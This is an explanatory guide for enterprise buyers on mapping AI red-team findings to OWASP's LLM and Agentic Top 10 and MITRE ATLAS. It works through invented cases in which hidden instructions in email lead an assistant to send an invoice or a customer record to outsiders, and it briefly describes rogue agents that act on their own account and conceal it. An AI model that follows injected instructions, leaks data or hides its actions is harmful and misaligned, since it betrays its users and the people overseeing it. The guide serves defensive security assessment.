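# Mapping AI security findings to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS for enterprise procurement: how it is done and what it shows

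## What OWASP's lists, MITRE ATLAS and a mapping are

Companies that buy AI products often ask suppliers for security test results, and many want those results sorted under two public frameworks. One is a pair of top-ten lists from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The other is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American research organisation MITRE maintains. The buyer may receive a report with the line "LLM01:2026, AML.T0051" next to a sentence about an email assistant, and then has to work out what the two codes mean for the product.

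Suppose the assistant summarises a user's mail and can also send replies. A tester sends the mailbox a message with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant forwards the invoice. The tester tries this twenty times and it works six times. The tester's written record is a *finding*, the recorded result of a security test, which states what the tester did, to which system, what happened and how often. Testing an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would is called *AI red teaming*. *Mapping* comes afterwards and means assigning the finding to one or more entries of a framework. Here the supplier has assigned it to LLM01:2026, the entry for prompt injection in OWASP's list, and to AML.T0051, the technique called LLM Prompt Injection in MITRE ATLAS.

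*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The email case is indirect injection, in which the text arrives inside content the model reads, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the product. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that trains security testers, attributes the weakness to how language models take input. The developer's instructions, the user's question, a retrieved document and last week's conversation all reach the model as one stream, and nothing in it marks which parts the model should treat as instructions. Databases have a similar problem with injected commands, which programmers can fix by keeping commands separate from data, but language models have no equivalent fix. According to HackerDNA, OWASP concedes in its own guidance that there is currently no reliable way to prevent prompt injection.

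A prompt injection finding alone therefore does not show that a supplier was careless. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP advises assuming an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do and where its output may go. In the email case, it is probably more useful to ask why a summary tool could send an invoice to a stranger without anyone's approval.

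### The OWASP lists

OWASP's original Top 10 covers web applications, and its LLM Top 10 covers applications built on large language models. OWASP's GenAI Security Project maintains the LLM list. OWASP (2026) says the project has more than 30,000 members, a figure that counts its LinkedIn members. The current edition is dated 3 August 2026 and is the third since 2023. SC Media listed the ten entries in order in an article produced in partnership with the project. HackerDNA gives the same order and says it checked the titles and ranking against OWASP's release and source repository.

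| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. |
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application gives out confidential, regulated or proprietary data. |
| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs, so a bad output becomes a damaging action. |
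| LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | A model, dataset or other part from a third party arrives flawed or tampered with. |
| LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data or the model itself, and the harmful behaviour is there before anyone types a prompt. |
| LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use lets an attacker run up costs, disrupt the service or copy the model. |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | The output is wrong, but credible enough that a person or an automated process acts on it. |
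| LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | Users get at material that only the model should see, such as the developer's instructions or descriptions of its tools. |
| LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that fetches documents for the model let an attacker plant results or learn about other customers' files. |
| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | Another program takes the model's output without checking it and runs it, for example as a database query or a command. |

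The number in a label is a rank, which OWASP set mainly by a vote among practitioners, with less weight given to recorded incidents. The rank applies to language-model applications in general and doesn't measure the severity of a particular finding. An LLM10 flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the supplier's servers could matter more to a buyer than an LLM01 finding in which a chatbot drops its polite tone. A label also needs its year, because LLM03 was Supply Chain in the 2025 edition and is now Excessive Agency.

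The ten entries also differ in kind. Prompt injection and poisoning are attacks, disclosure and misinformation are outcomes, and excessive agency and improper output handling are faults in the application's design. One event can therefore correctly map to several entries. In the email case, the injected text belongs under LLM01 and the lost invoice under LLM02. LLM03, excessive agency, also applies. According to HackerDNA, OWASP divides it into too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and an assistant that can email outsiders without human approval has at least the last of these. A report that lists only LLM01 records how the attacker got in but omits why the attack caused harm.

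OWASP defines LLM01 more broadly than the everyday meaning of prompt injection. In Infosecurity Magazine's paraphrase, the input may come from a legitimate or a malicious user, as long as the model behaves in a way the developer did not intend. A finding under LLM01 therefore need not involve an attacker, and readers can tell whether it did only from the description of the test.

In December 2025, OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It covers AI agents, systems in which a model plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools. OWASP (2025) said the list is meant to help organisations identify and reduce the risks of autonomous agents. In the same release, Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said that the older list would remain a core resource with regular updates, so the new list does not replace it.

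The agentic entries run from ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative, the group within OWASP that wrote them. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, attached real incidents to most of them:

- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. The example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made a workplace assistant leak data.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse, and ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. An agent turns a legitimate tool to a destructive end, or leaked credentials let it work far outside its intended scope.
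- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, and ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution. The first concerns poisoned components that an agent picks up while it runs. The second concerns plain-language instructions that end in an attacker's code running on a machine.
- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning. Planted content goes on shaping the agent's behaviour long after the first exchange.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, and ASI08, Cascading Failures. Both arise where several agents or automated steps depend on one another.
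- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, and ASI10, Rogue Agents. A polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful, or the agent acts on its own account and conceals it.

OWASP called the first of these "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in its press release, while the leaders called it "Agent Goal Hijack" in their blog post. Citing entries by number avoids this confusion.

According to the 2026 edition of the LLM list, the LLM Top 10 applies while the model is a component inside an application. Once the model can act, with tools it can call, memory that persists between sessions and downstream effects, the Agentic Top 10 covers the risk. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a software vendor's guide, adds that many real incidents fall between these two categories and that OWASP advises reading both lists. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another vendor, likewise reports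 OWASP's warning that neither list is complete on its own.

The two lists overlap. Excessive Agency ranks third on the list for components, although it is about what a model can do with its tools, and OWASP cross-references the other list to address this. The email assistant can send mail, which makes it an actor by this test, so its finding could carry ASI01 as well as LLM01. If a supplier sells an agent and its report uses only labels from the LLM list, the buyer has reason to ask whether anyone considered the agentic entries.

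### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE built it with Microsoft and other contributors, and it started in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and took its present name in 2021, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry on the security training site CyberDefenders. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks.

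The top level is the *tactic*, the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Exfiltration (getting data out) or Impact. Most tactics would be familiar to anyone who defends a network, but a few, such as AI Model Access, are specific to attacks on AI systems. Each tactic contains *techniques*, the ways of achieving that aim, and many techniques divide further into sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes tactics as the "why" of an attack and techniques as the "how". ATLAS also includes *mitigations*, which are defensive measures linked to the techniques they counter, and *case studies*, which break particular attacks down into the techniques the attacker used.

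In ATLAS codes, AML stands for adversarial machine learning and T for technique, and a sub-technique has three more digits after a second point. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of the data in which AML.T0001 is a search for published analyses of a model's weaknesses, listed under the tactic Reconnaissance. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records the addition of Triggered to the sub-techniques of LLM Prompt Injection. Triggered covers planted text that takes effect only when a later event sets it off.

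The same update added Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, a technique that closely fits the email case, where the attacker got the invoice out by having the assistant use its own send function. The ATLAS half of the supplier's label is as incomplete as the OWASP half, because it includes AML.T0051 for how the instruction got in but no code for how the data got out.

Since that update, of September 2025, each technique in the data also has a maturity level, by which MITRE means how much evidence there is that the technique works:

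- *Feasible*: somebody has shown it to work in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has been effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- *Realized*: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

CyberDefenders correctly describes every technique as backed by published research or a documented incident, but that evidence ranges from a laboratory result to a crime. The levels let a reader tell these apart. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by level, so that defenders can weigh emerging threats against established ones. Similarly, if a supplier had time to test only some techniques, a buyer can fairly ask whether the realized ones were among them. A technique's level does not show whether it will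 work against a particular product, because a well-built assistant may completely resist a realized technique, while a merely feasible one may work every time.

ATLAS is much larger than the OWASP lists and grows quickly. Release 2026.05, which MITRE last modified on 27 May 2026, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to the copy of MITRE's data file in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). The September 2025 release had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter note, so a report from this autumn may well cite a version later than 2026.05. If a report cites no version, readers can't tell which set of techniques the supplier used.

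### How the two frameworks differ, and what they are for

An OWASP entry is a kind of risk in an application, while an ATLAS entry is something an attacker does. The two nearly coincide for prompt injection, so the entries in "LLM01:2026, AML.T0051" match more closely than those in most pairs.

In other places, the LLM Top 10 and ATLAS do not overlap. Misinformation (LLM07) can occur without an attacker, since Infosecurity Magazine lists hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data among its causes, so it fits poorly in ATLAS, a catalogue of adversary behaviour. ATLAS includes techniques such as Search Victim-Owned Websites and Acquire Infrastructure, which an attacker uses before touching the product. These matter to a security team reconstructing an attack, but they give the supplier no flaw to fix, and the LLM Top 10 has no entry for them. An empty row in either framework can therefore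 be no cause for concern, but it may also mean that nobody tested, and the row looks the same in both cases.

Because the frameworks use different vocabularies, several organisations publish tables, called *crosswalks*, that link the entries of one framework to those of another. The 2026 LLM Top 10 includes one as an appendix, which links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and the Agentic Top 10. A mapping starts from an event in a test of one product, whereas a crosswalk is the same for every product. The two can look identical in a supplier's report, and a supplier can copy an ATLAS code from a crosswalk without examining the finding.

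OWASP and MITRE offer their frameworks as guidance and reference material, not as standards that a product passes or fails. OWASP says on its page for the initiative behind the LLM list that the aim is to identify, document and raise awareness of the most critical risks. OWASP (2026) presents the new edition as a guide for developers, architects and security teams, with explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations. OWASP calls the Agentic Top 10 "a clear starting point" for reducing the risks of agents. CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* states more bluntly, "Neither list is a compliance framework." Cunningham and Dotter call ATLAS a knowledge base and describe using it to prioritise threats and to imitate attacks as defence practice.

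"OWASP-compliant" has no agreed meaning in a supplier's answer to a questionnaire. A list of ten risks is not a set of requirements, and the blog post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues sets no product test or passing score. The post could still suggest that products can earn an OWASP mark, because its title includes "The Benchmark for Agentic Security" and it announces an Agentic Adoption Challenge with "recognition, certification" for organisations that put the list to work. A buyer can reasonably ask which entries the supplier tested, on which version of the product, and what the results were.

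## Why enterprise buyers ask for mapped findings

Security test results usually reach a buyer as attachments to a questionnaire, and a mapping arrives with them if the supplier has made one. RockCyber, a security consultancy, describes the purchase in six steps for a team that has about two weeks to decide and no AI specialists of its own:

1. The security lead and the business sponsor write down what the product does and which data it touches, and set a risk tier. An agent that can act on its own goes in the highest tier.
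2. An analyst sends the questionnaire and asks for a document behind every answer, or a written "we do not do this".
3. The analyst labels each important claim as verified, partly verified or vendor assertion only.
4. The security lead and the lawyers record which risks the supplier controls, which the buyer controls, and which fall between the two.
5. The chief information security officer, or whoever signs off, approves the product, approves it with contract conditions, allows a limited pilot, or declines.
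6. Whoever keeps the list of suppliers repeats the review, every quarter for the highest tier.

The analyst is therefore the first to read any test results, and the results affect the decision in step five through the label the analyst gives them. RockCyber's guide suggests that the buyer ask whether the supplier has done red teaming, "who ran it, and can we see a summary". It does not suggest asking for OWASP or ATLAS codes, even though its author, a consultant, also helped write OWASP's LLM list.

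The guide includes a worked example similar to the email assistant. A financial technology company wants a tool that drafts replies to customers, and the supplier provides a two-page summary of an internal red-team exercise. The analyst finds that the summary says little about method, asks for more detail and gets a reasonable answer, but still rates it partly verified. The company agrees to a sixty-day pilot in which its own staff plant injection attempts in test emails. It also has the supplier promise in the contract not to train on its data and to give thirty days' notice of model changes. Codes beside the findings would have helped the analyst see which risks the summary covered, but the analyst's doubts were about who had done the testing and how.

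A supplier has good reason to sort its findings under framework codes when the buyer's questionnaire uses the same codes. Glacis' *AI Security Questionnaire Template* (2026), from a company that sells help with supplier assessments, has more than 80 questions, many of which list a framework code and the evidence to attach. The question on defences against prompt injection is labelled OWASP LLM01. The question on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions, is labelled AML.T0054 and includes a request for a red-team report.

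The template's codes need checking, though. Glacis describes the OWASP list as updated in 2025, but tags its question about unauthorised tool use LLM08, the number for Excessive Agency in the 2023 edition. In the 2025 edition LLM08 was Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and it is now Hidden Context Exposure. A supplier that follows the tag literally will attach evidence about the wrong subject. Glacis also lists red teaming as one of its eight categories, but the default scoring gives all the weight to the other seven. Red-team results therefore affect the score only through questions in those categories, such as one under model security that requests "summary findings and remediation status".

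### What the standard questionnaires ask

Many buyers start from a standard questionnaire. State of AI, a consultant's website, lists three that enterprise buyers use: the SIG from Shared Assessments, a supplier-risk organisation; HECVAT from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education; and the AI-CAIQ from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The AI-CAIQ is based on the AI Controls Matrix, a set of security controls that the alliance also publishes.

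None of three published descriptions of these documents mentions OWASP's lists or ATLAS. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists the frameworks the SIG connects to, and Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) does the same for the alliance's matrix. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from a company that sells software for handling HECVAT, summarises the university questionnaire.

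| Document | Size | Linked AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 21 risk domains, one of them AI | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST AI RMF |
| AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | 247 controls in 18 domains | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST AI RMF, EU AI Act, BSI AIC4, AIUC-1 |
| AI-CAIQ v1.1 | 320 questions | Follows the matrix |
| HECVAT 4 | 321 questions, 32 of them on AI | NIST AI RMF |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and the NIST AI RMF is a voluntary risk framework from the American standards agency. BSI AIC4 is a German government catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services, and AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents.

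Shared Assessments sells a licence that includes the SIG questions for $7,000 a year. In *Coming Soon*, a post on the 2026 edition, the organisation says that references to ISO 42001 help buyers assess suppliers' AI practices for "fairness, transparency, and accountability". Judging by that description, the AI part is more about how a supplier governs AI than about what happened when somebody attacked the product.

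The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) pairs the matrix's controls with questions, such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and leaves room for a justification and evidence. A supplier can truthfully answer yes to that question without having tested anything. But the matrix also has 13 controls on model security that address threats such as prompt injection and poisoning.

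The Cloud Security Alliance mentions OWASP in its instructions to auditors. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), an auditor should look for "records of red teaming or penetration testing done by independent specialists" and check that security testing aligns with relevant standards, such as the OWASP LLM Top 10 and the NIST framework. A mapping would be convenient evidence of that alignment, but the alliance doesn't set how many entries to test. It also uses three slightly different names for the OWASP list within a few controls and gives no edition for any of them.

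Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommends that suppliers draw on the same list when they write their audit policies. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommends that buyers obtain the provider's audit report and look for gaps that matter to their own use. A buyer who follows this advice may read only the auditor's conclusion and not see the mapping, which can stay in the auditor's file.

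EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* describes HECVAT as a single questionnaire on security, privacy, accessibility and compliance. Suppliers answer its AI questions only if they report AI features in use or planned within twelve months. According to SaltyCloud's summary, these questions cover whether users' inputs are used to train the model, how quickly the supplier can switch AI features off, what limits apply to plugins and tools, and whether a person approves high-impact actions. One question, AILM-01, concerns default permissions. HECVAT Pro's *Default AI Permission Restrictions*, an outside explainer, compares a well-configured AI to a new employee who gets a visitor badge instead of master keys. OWASP's Excessive Agency entry covers the same subject, but a university can ask about it without using the OWASP code.

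Version 4 of HECVAT dropped version 3's crosswalk from its questions to NIST, ISO and other standards. SaltyCloud says the change streamlines the questionnaire and reduces suppliers' confusion about framework alignment. The crosswalk did not cover OWASP or ATLAS, but its removal is some evidence that not every group of buyers wants more mapping.

Some control sets cite OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' security controls, has published draft requirements for AI systems. It cites MITRE ATLAS and several OWASP documents as sources for one requirement and OWASP's 2023 LLM Top 10 for another. These citations show where the requirements came from, but a supplier could meet the requirements without mapping any findings to either framework.

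### Review questions built on the OWASP list

The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* is a questionnaire whose headings come from OWASP. The university's security staff use it with their own development teams, but a buyer could put most of the questions to a supplier unchanged. Under Prompt Injection, they ask, "What is being done to detect prompt injection attempts?" Under Excessive Agency, they ask seven questions, including "What dangerous actions can the LLM perform?" For the email assistant, an honest answer would have included sending mail to strangers.

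The university last updated the page in July 2026, shortly before OWASP's new edition, so the page uses the 2025 numbering. The appendices keep questions on three 2023 entries that OWASP has since dropped, including Model Theft, because teams may still find them useful. The university evidently treats the list as a starting point for discussion.

The questions under a heading can also miss the risk it names. The University of Illinois has six questions under Improper Output Handling. They cover the model's origin, anonymising training data, filtering for sensitive information, monitoring, logging and reviewing responses. None covers whether anything checks the output before it reaches a database or a command line, so a team could answer all six well and still have this vulnerability.

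### What a mapping does for the buyer

The most dependable benefit is a shared vocabulary. In the purchase RockCyber describes, an analyst, a security lead, a lawyer and a senior executive may all handle the same file. They can all look up the definition of "LLM03:2026" and use it again for the next supplier. The supplier's engineers can look it up too, which avoids some arguments about what the buyer meant.

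Buyers also want to compare suppliers, but the labels help much less with this. Two suppliers can each report three findings under LLM01, one after twenty attempts against a demonstration version and the other after several thousand against the product on sale. A buyer who counts findings per category would rate the two equally, and may even favour a supplier that reports fewer findings because it tested less.

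A mapping is more useful as a check for omitted topics. If a supplier has sent nothing under Data and Model Poisoning, the buyer can see the gap and ask about it. The same gap would be hard to spot in forty pages of unsorted results. As the Illinois questions show, this check works only at the level of headings, so the buyer still has to read the material under each one.

Many companies keep a *risk register*, a list of known risks with an owner and a planned response for each, and want supplier findings to fit into it. If the register follows ISO 42001 or the NIST framework, OWASP codes must be translated again, and some detail will probably be lost. For example, a finding about a forwarded invoice may end up on a register line as broad as "AI security testing". Bregkou illustrates the gap between technical controls and a governance framework. Of the alliance's 247 controls, only 18 have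 a full match in NIST's AI documents and 110 have no match, because NIST covers much of infrastructure security in other publications.

Finally, a buyer may want a record of its due diligence. A dated, mapped report shows that somebody asked about a set of known risks and that the supplier replied, but not how the buyer judged the reply. RockCyber's confidence labels are better for showing that, since they let the board see later whether the company "took a known bet or got blindsided".

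### Why suppliers provide one, and who sells the work

Suppliers mainly want to shorten the sale. State of AI reports that a questionnaire takes a supplier 20 to 40 hours and that security assessment adds four to eight weeks to a deal, although both figures come from companies that sell help with questionnaires. The University of Massachusetts advises suppliers to keep a completed HECVAT on file because a quick response "accelerates the entire contract process". EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* also promotes the toolkit as an efficient way to present data protection practices to colleges. A mapped report saves time in a similar way, because the supplier sorts its findings once and sends them to every customer who asks.

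Both Glacis and State of AI warn buyers about suppliers who build on another company's model and claim to inherit its security. Mapped findings can also answer this common suspicion if they come from tests of the supplier's own application, because they show that somebody examined the part the supplier built.

Some suppliers map their defences instead of their findings. Splunk's *OWASP LLM Compliance* sorts an AI assistant's protections under OWASP entries. Under Sensitive Information Disclosure, it describes a rule in the code that stops the values a tool returns from going to the model's vendor. That is specific enough for a buyer to ask good questions about, but it describes how the product should behave. A buyer who wants to know what happened under attack also needs test results.

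Other companies earn money from the mapping or from products the categories help to sell. ReversingLabs, a security vendor, reports that OWASP's guide to products for these risks has grown from fewer than 30 listings to nearly 200. OWASP announced the 2026 LLM list and new sponsors in the same press release. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, sits on the project's board and is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. Many of these businesses benefit from more demand for OWASP labels, so a seller's claim that buyers insist on them deserves some caution.

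The data on buyer demand is poor. State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* cites a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations, in which 15% had AI clauses in their supplier codes of conduct and 14% had audited at least half of their suppliers. The report treats that 15% as the buyers who "ask today" and predicts that 70% will require evidence by 2027. But a buyer can have an AI clause in its code of conduct without asking suppliers for test results, let alone for OWASP codes.

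Glacis cites a 2024 Secureframe study for the claim that 87% of organisations escalate when a supplier does not respond. State of AI credits the figure to Glacis but also applies it to suppliers who claim inherited security, which is a different situation. Neither the 15% nor the 87% measures how often buyers ask for a mapping.

Sellers of other frameworks report demand for those frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, written by a company that certifies organisations against ISO 42001, says that stakeholders increasingly expect evidence based on the NIST framework, ISO 42001 or AIUC-1. Its examples do not include OWASP's lists.

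### What the law and public buyers require

OWASP's categories only partly match the documentation duties in the European Union's AI Act, which mentions neither OWASP nor ATLAS. A buyer may still hear that they correspond, and Glacis encourages the idea by placing OWASP codes and articles of the Act side by side in one template.

The nearest provision is Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but probably not an ordinary email assistant. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. LLM05:2026 fits the two kinds of poisoning well and LLM02:2026 overlaps with attacks on confidentiality, but Article 15 does not list prompt injection or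 runaway costs separately.

Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act set out the documentation duties. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to describe their cybersecurity measures and keep dated, signed test reports, and they may organise those reports as they like. A mapped report could go into this documentation, but the unmapped findings would serve equally well if they were complete.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery.

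Glacis also attaches Article 55 to its question about red teaming. That article requires adversarial testing only from companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, so a supplier that builds an application on somebody else's model would not normally have that duty. The same template includes a question about the safe harbour in Colorado's AI Act. SaltyCloud reports that this law never took effect because the state replaced it in May 2026 with documentation and consumer-notice duties that start in 2027.

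Public bodies can also set conditions as buyers. UMass requests the HECVAT, a form that includes questions about how a supplier's AI features work, at the start of procurement. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Risk Assessment* (2025) gives state bodies a method for evaluating generative AI systems, aligned with the NIST framework and a state executive order. A supplier to UMass or a California state body will probably need to organise its answers by that buyer's document before it needs OWASP codes.

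The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the OWASP LLM Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS among its references. The code is voluntary, and their inclusion does not oblige developers to label findings with either framework.

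## How to map a finding, step by step

Mappings often go wrong when the tester picks the codes first and then describes the event to suit them. It is safer to write down what happened before opening either framework, and to rate severity separately from the labels. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the system under test: the exact model version, instructions, tools, data and permissions.
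2. Record the attack path, the result and the number of attempts.
3. Separate the cause, the enabling condition and the consequence.
4. Choose the OWASP entries.
5. Choose an ATLAS technique for each step of the attack.
6. Rate the severity from the facts alone.
7. Write a reason for each label.
8. Have a second person map the finding independently, then settle the differences.

In this invented example, a software company sells an email assistant to customer-service teams. Someone outside the company sends the assistant a message containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads it, looks up a customer record and sends the record to an outside address. The attack succeeds in 14 of 200 attempts.

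### Recording the system and the attack

The result of "14 of 200" applies only to the assistant as it was set up for the test. It no longer describes the product if the developers change the model or let the assistant write only to known contacts. The tester therefore notes that this was build 4.2, running on a hosted model that the company had fixed to one dated version. The assistant has three tools, which read the mailbox, look up a customer and send an email. It can open every customer's record and write to any address, and nobody has to approve a message first. All the customers in the test system are made up, so a successful attack harms nobody.

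Permissions need the most care here, because the choice of labels depends on them. If a record said only "email assistant, build 4.2", nobody could later tell whether Excessive Agency applied.

The attack path comes next, in plain sentences and in the order in which things happened. MITRE (2026) did something similar on a larger scale when its Center for Threat-Informed Defense investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The team mapped the behaviour it saw to ATLAS and drew the sequence as a flow. From that it worked out the "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". For complicated incidents, MITRE's *Blog Posts* page describes Attack Flow, which helps defenders turn evidence into connected diagrams of this kind. The email assistant needs only four lines:

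- An outsider sends a message containing hidden instructions to the company's mailbox.
- The assistant reads the message and follows the instructions.
- The assistant looks up a customer record.
- The assistant emails the record to an outside address.

Even this short path has a likely chokepoint, which is the assistant's ability to write to strangers. Without that ability, the first three steps could still succeed, but the record would stay inside the company.

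The tester also has to say what counted as a success. On its page *AI Red Teaming*, OWASP counts an injection as successful when the model acts on the injected instructions, and asks how far a partial injection got and what it enabled. Suppose the logs show that in 200 attempts, the assistant only summarised the message 155 times, looked up the customer record without sending it 31 times, and looked up the record and sent it 14 times. By OWASP's definition, the injection succeeded 45 times, while data left the company 14 times. Both numbers belong in the finding's record, each with its definition of success. Estimating how well either number predicts the next 200 attempts requires statistics.

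### Cause, enabling condition and consequence

The *cause* is the input that changed the assistant's behaviour, here the hidden instructions. The *consequence* is the harm, here a stranger receiving a customer's details. The *enabling condition* is whatever in the product's design allowed that change to do harm.

The enabling condition is the hardest of these to identify because it existed before the attack and no log entry records it. A simple test is to imagine changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. If a person had to approve every email to an outside address, the assistant would still follow the hidden instructions, but the record would probably not get out. The missing approval is an enabling condition. The assistant's access to every customer's record is another, since an assistant that could open only the sender's own record could not have disclosed anyone else's details.

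Separating a finding's cause, enabling conditions and consequence helps the buyer because each part leads to a different question. No supplier can promise to remove the cause, since there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. The supplier can change the enabling conditions, often within weeks, so the buyer can ask for a date. The buyer's lawyers will want to know the consequence, because it determines whose data is at stake.

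The evidence for the cause and the consequence may also differ. In the example, 45 attempts show the cause and only 14 show the consequence. If the assistant had looked up the record every time but never sent it, the tester would still have a prompt injection finding but no disclosure to an outsider. OWASP also separates the two in its GenAI Red Teaming Manual, whose eight phases include exploitation and impact assessment, according to OWASP's *Resources Library*.

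### Choosing the OWASP entries

With the parts separated, the entries from the LLM Top 10 follow fairly easily:

- **LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection**, is the cause. Text in an incoming message changed what the assistant did.
- **LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency**, is the enabling condition. Sending email is part of this assistant's job, so it does not have too much functionality. But access to every customer's record is too much permission, and sending without approval is too much autonomy.
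- **LLM02:2026, Sensitive Information Disclosure**, is the consequence. A confidential record reached somebody who had no right to it.

LLM02 arguably applies. CyberSaint summarises the entry as a model revealing personal or proprietary data "through its outputs", and the instruction that passed the record to the mail tool was an output because the model wrote it. A strict reader might object that the assistant never displayed the record to the attacker, but the customer is no better off because the data was emailed instead.

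The mapper should also note the categories that almost fit. LLM10:2026, Improper Output Handling, does not fit because no program ran the model's output as a command or a database query, although the mail tool did accept an address from the model without checking it. LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure, does not fit because a customer record isn't material meant only for the model. LLM05:2026, Data and Model Poisoning, does not fit because the hidden message didn't alter the model or the customer database.

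The assistant uses tools and acts without asking, so the Agentic Top 10 also applies. The failure started with ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, because the attacker's aim replaced the user's. ASI02, Tool Misuse, also fits because the assistant then used two legitimate tools harmfully.

ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, depends on whether the user could have opened the same customer record without the assistant, which testers can easily forget to note. In the example she could, because the company lets its whole service team see every customer. The assistant therefore gave the attacker no access beyond the user's own, so the mapper leaves ASI03 out. If the assistant had used an account with more privileges than hers, ASI03 would belong in the mapping.

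Finally, the mapper should check each code's number and title against OWASP's own document, because secondary sources can get them wrong. For example, a Cyber Security News article on the 2026 edition lists Unbounded Consumption as LLM10, its number in the previous edition, but it is now LLM06.

### Choosing the ATLAS techniques

The mapper now goes through the attack path again and looks for an ATLAS technique at each step. The codes and names in this table are from release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

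| Step in the example | Technique | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives in the mailbox | AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | The technique covers malicious prompts left where an AI will later read them, and MITRE names email as one such place. |
| The instructions are hidden from human readers | AML.T0068 LLM Prompt Obfuscation | It covers ways of hiding injected text from people or from filters. |
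| The assistant reads and follows the instructions | AML.T0051.001 LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | The text reached the model through content it processed, and the attacker never used the product. |
| The assistant uses its tools for the attacker | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | The attacker got the agent to call tools that the attacker could not reach directly. |
| The assistant looks up a customer record | AML.T0085.001 Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | A tool fetched the data from one of the company's own systems. |
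| The assistant emails the record out | AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sending emails is MITRE's first example of this technique. |

Several of these techniques overlap, so a step sometimes has more than one correct code. The lookup and the email are both tool invocations, so AML.T0053 overlaps with the two codes below it. MITRE says in its entry for another technique, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, that the same activity may also count as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application.

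MITRE defines Triggered prompt injection as an injection set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment. Read loosely, this would cover almost every indirect injection, including the one in the example, where a user asked the assistant to go through the mail. A workable rule is to keep Triggered for text that waits for a further event after the model has read it. The hidden instructions in the example took effect as soon as the assistant read them, so Indirect is the better choice.

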